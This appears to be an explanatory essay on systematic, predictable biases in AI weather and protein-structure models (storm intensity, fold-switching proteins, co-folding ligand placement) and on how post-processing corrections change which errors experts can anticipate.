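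The AI models' lead in predicting heat records depends heavily on the reference data. For 2022, one of the two standard global datasets had about 623,000 heat records and the other 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The AI models lost much of their lead when Wessel and colleagues used the dataset that Zhang's team had mainly used. They were ahead again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores for records 7% to 10% better in three-day forecasts. The study covers one variable in one year, so the newer models may still underestimate record cold or wind.

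The direction of the error is clearer for storms outside the tropics. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 1,000 such storms over one winter in seven AI models. The models forecast the tracks about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, but they persistently made the storms too weak. The hurricane correction doesn't fix this, because it applies only to tropical cyclones.

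### Proteins with two shapes

AlphaFold predicts the structure of most single proteins accurately, but some proteins have more than one structure. A fold-switching protein rearranges part of its structure in response to a trigger, such as binding to another molecule. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). Laboratories had already determined both structures of each protein, and AlphaFold's developers had probably trained it on most of them.

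The researchers counted a method as successful on a protein only if its models included both of the protein's shapes. AlphaFold3 succeeded with 7 of the 92 proteins, even though the researchers gave it the molecules that trigger the switch where its server allowed. Two other methods altered AlphaFold2's alignment of related sequences to get different shapes from it, and succeeded with 7 and 18 proteins. Together, all the methods produced more than 280,000 models and found both shapes for 32 proteins, or 35%. About 280,000 further models of seven fold-switching proteins outside the training data included the second shape of only one.

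AlphaFold's confidence scores were a good guide to its models of single proteins in CASP16, but choosing models by confidence made results worse for proteins with two known shapes. With the most successful method, about 30% of all models matched neither shape, while nearly 70% of the models with the highest confidence matched neither.

Which of AlphaFold's errors an expert can predict depends on what they know about the protein. Suppose a biologist has solved a protein's usual structure, and experiments show that the protein refolds when it binds to a partner. If AlphaFold returns the usual structure for the bound protein too, the biologist can say that the prediction is probably wrong and too close to the usual structure, but not what the bound structure looks like. If nobody suspected that the protein refolds, the biologist would have no reason to doubt the prediction.

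Some of the missing information was available to AlphaFold2. Another program found evidence for both shapes in the alignments of 56 proteins, but AlphaFold2 predicted only one shape for 35 of them. So some of the failures are evidence against same-information efficiency, at least relative to someone who can run that program.

Newer models seem to have the same weakness. A January 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, reports that deep-learning models readily predict a protein's dominant shape but often have trouble predicting its alternative shape. The review covers models such as Boltz-2, which came out after the 2024 study.

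### Binding sites that no longer exist

AlphaFold3 and some similar programs are co-folding models, which predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it, including small ones called ligands. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether these programs' predictions change when the ligand's binding site is destroyed.

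They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the enzyme help to hold it. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids around the ATP in three different ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that held the ATP in place
- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket
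- with amino acids unlike the original ones, which changes the pocket's shape and chemistry

They then gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four programs still put the ATP in essentially the same position. With phenylalanine, a chemist would expect the pocket to have no room for the ATP, but two of the programs left it entirely inside. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

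The structure of CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, whose structure with a drug-like inhibitor was not. Three of the four programs kept the inhibitor in nearly the same position after every change. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites in 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. After each type of change, AlphaFold3 kept the bound molecule in its original position in more than half of the complexes it had previously predicted correctly.

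An expert who knows that a mutation has removed the binding site can predict that the program will err by keeping the ligand too close to its old position. This matters to a drug company that wants to know whether a mutation stops a drug from binding, because an unchanged prediction is poor evidence that the drug still works.

The researchers inferred the expected answers from chemistry, since nobody had measured the structures of the altered proteins. These answers are most convincing for the pockets full of phenylalanine. In the pockets lined with glycine, a ligand might sometimes still bind weakly. A co-folding program also has to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would not bind. The programs do respond to some chemical changes. When the researchers attached methyl groups to a sugar, which made it fit its pocket less well, Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first methyl group, and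 AlphaFold3 moved it out gradually.

The four programs date from 2024 or earlier, so these tests don't show whether the latest ones make the same mistake. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, a study from August 2026, still describes concerns that such programs get inflated benchmark scores because the benchmarks overlap with their training data.

### How long a known bias lasts

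Perhaps such examples don't matter much because they go out of date. Developers who read about a predictable error can remove it, so a list of a system's known biases would mostly describe its older versions. Similarly, a share price that tends to rise every January may stop doing so once investors notice and buy in December.

The hurricane bias shows that correcting a predictable error can take years. Researchers had reported by 2024 that AI weather models made tropical cyclones too weak. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (Gomez, Poulain-Auzeau and colleagues, 2025) presented a correction for AI models other than ECMWF's and showed that even simple linear formulas could extract useful information about a storm's strength from the models' output. By the time ECMWF announced its own correction in August 2026, forecasters had been able to predict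 the direction of the error for about two years.

Trading can correct a share price, but a model keeps its bias until its developers change it, and they may have reasons not to. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* traces much of AIFS's tendency to forecast storms that are too weak to a training stage called rollout, in which the model learns to forecast several steps ahead from its own earlier output. Without rollout, the bias shrank considerably and the wind forecasts were about as good as the physics-based model's, but the model kept only most of its improvement in track forecasts. Developers may therefore get better forecasts overall by keeping rollout and correcting the wind speed afterwards.

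Routine post-processing can remove some biases before anyone has written about them. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) applied the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's standard corrections to AIFS without changing any settings. For each place and lead time, these corrections subtract the model's average error over the previous 30 days from the new forecast. They also adjust the probabilities to match how often events have recently occurred.

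At 569 Australian weather stations from April to July 2024, the corrections improved AIFS's forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind about as much as they improved those of two physics-based models, sometimes by the equivalent of a few days of lead time. AIFS therefore made the same sort of recurring local errors as the physics-based models, even though it was often more accurate. Adding AIFS to a blend of the other two models made the blend significantly more accurate, even where AIFS was not the best of the three.

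Some predictable errors remained. The system learns its corrections from a map of estimated conditions, which has its own biases compared with the weather stations. The remaining errors also changed with lead time. Trotta and colleagues think this may be because the 30 days of past errors are more out of date for longer forecasts. If so, a forecaster might still be able to predict the direction of errors in the corrected ten-day forecasts when the seasons change.

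### The model or the model with its corrections

Whether a system is efficient depends on the version. AIFS alone was clearly not efficient at forecasting hurricane winds relative to anyone who knew about its bias, but with the new correction it may be much closer. A forecaster who knows only that AIFS makes storms too weak can greatly improve the uncorrected version's forecasts, but would probably make the corrected version's forecasts worse by correcting the same error twice.

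For a company or weather service that wants to know whether its experts still add value, the relevant version is the one those experts see, and it matters little who wrote the correction. Who wrote it does matter for claims about what AI can do without people. If a model is efficient only because people keep finding its biases and arranging corrections, then people's knowledge is still improving the forecasts, just at a different point in the process.

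The hurricane correction shows how people and software might divide the work. One scientist, Anna Allen, set the goal, specified the data and decided how to measure success. Claude Fable 5, an AI model working as a coding agent, designed the 112 quantities, wrote and trained the program and ran the tests within a few hours. Its first version was too complicated, so it was told to simplify it and did. Allen and colleagues then checked the results. People knew that the forecasts made storms too weak, and the software worked out how much to add for each storm. If other corrections can be built as quickly, forecasters may have less time to benefit from knowing about a bias before software corrects it, though testing a correction and putting it into daily use will still take longer than writing it.

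Corrections can also create predictable errors. The program raised AIFS's wind forecasts by about 27 knots on average in the 2025 tests. Suppose ECMWF changes how it trains AIFS and halves the bias, from about 29 knots too low to 14. If the program still added 27 knots, the forecasts would be about 13 knots too high. The program might adjust to some extent, because it uses the model's forecast as an input, but it would have been trained on the old version's errors. A forecaster who knew about the change could predict before the first storm of the season that the forecasts would be too high, and would be right until someone retrained the program.
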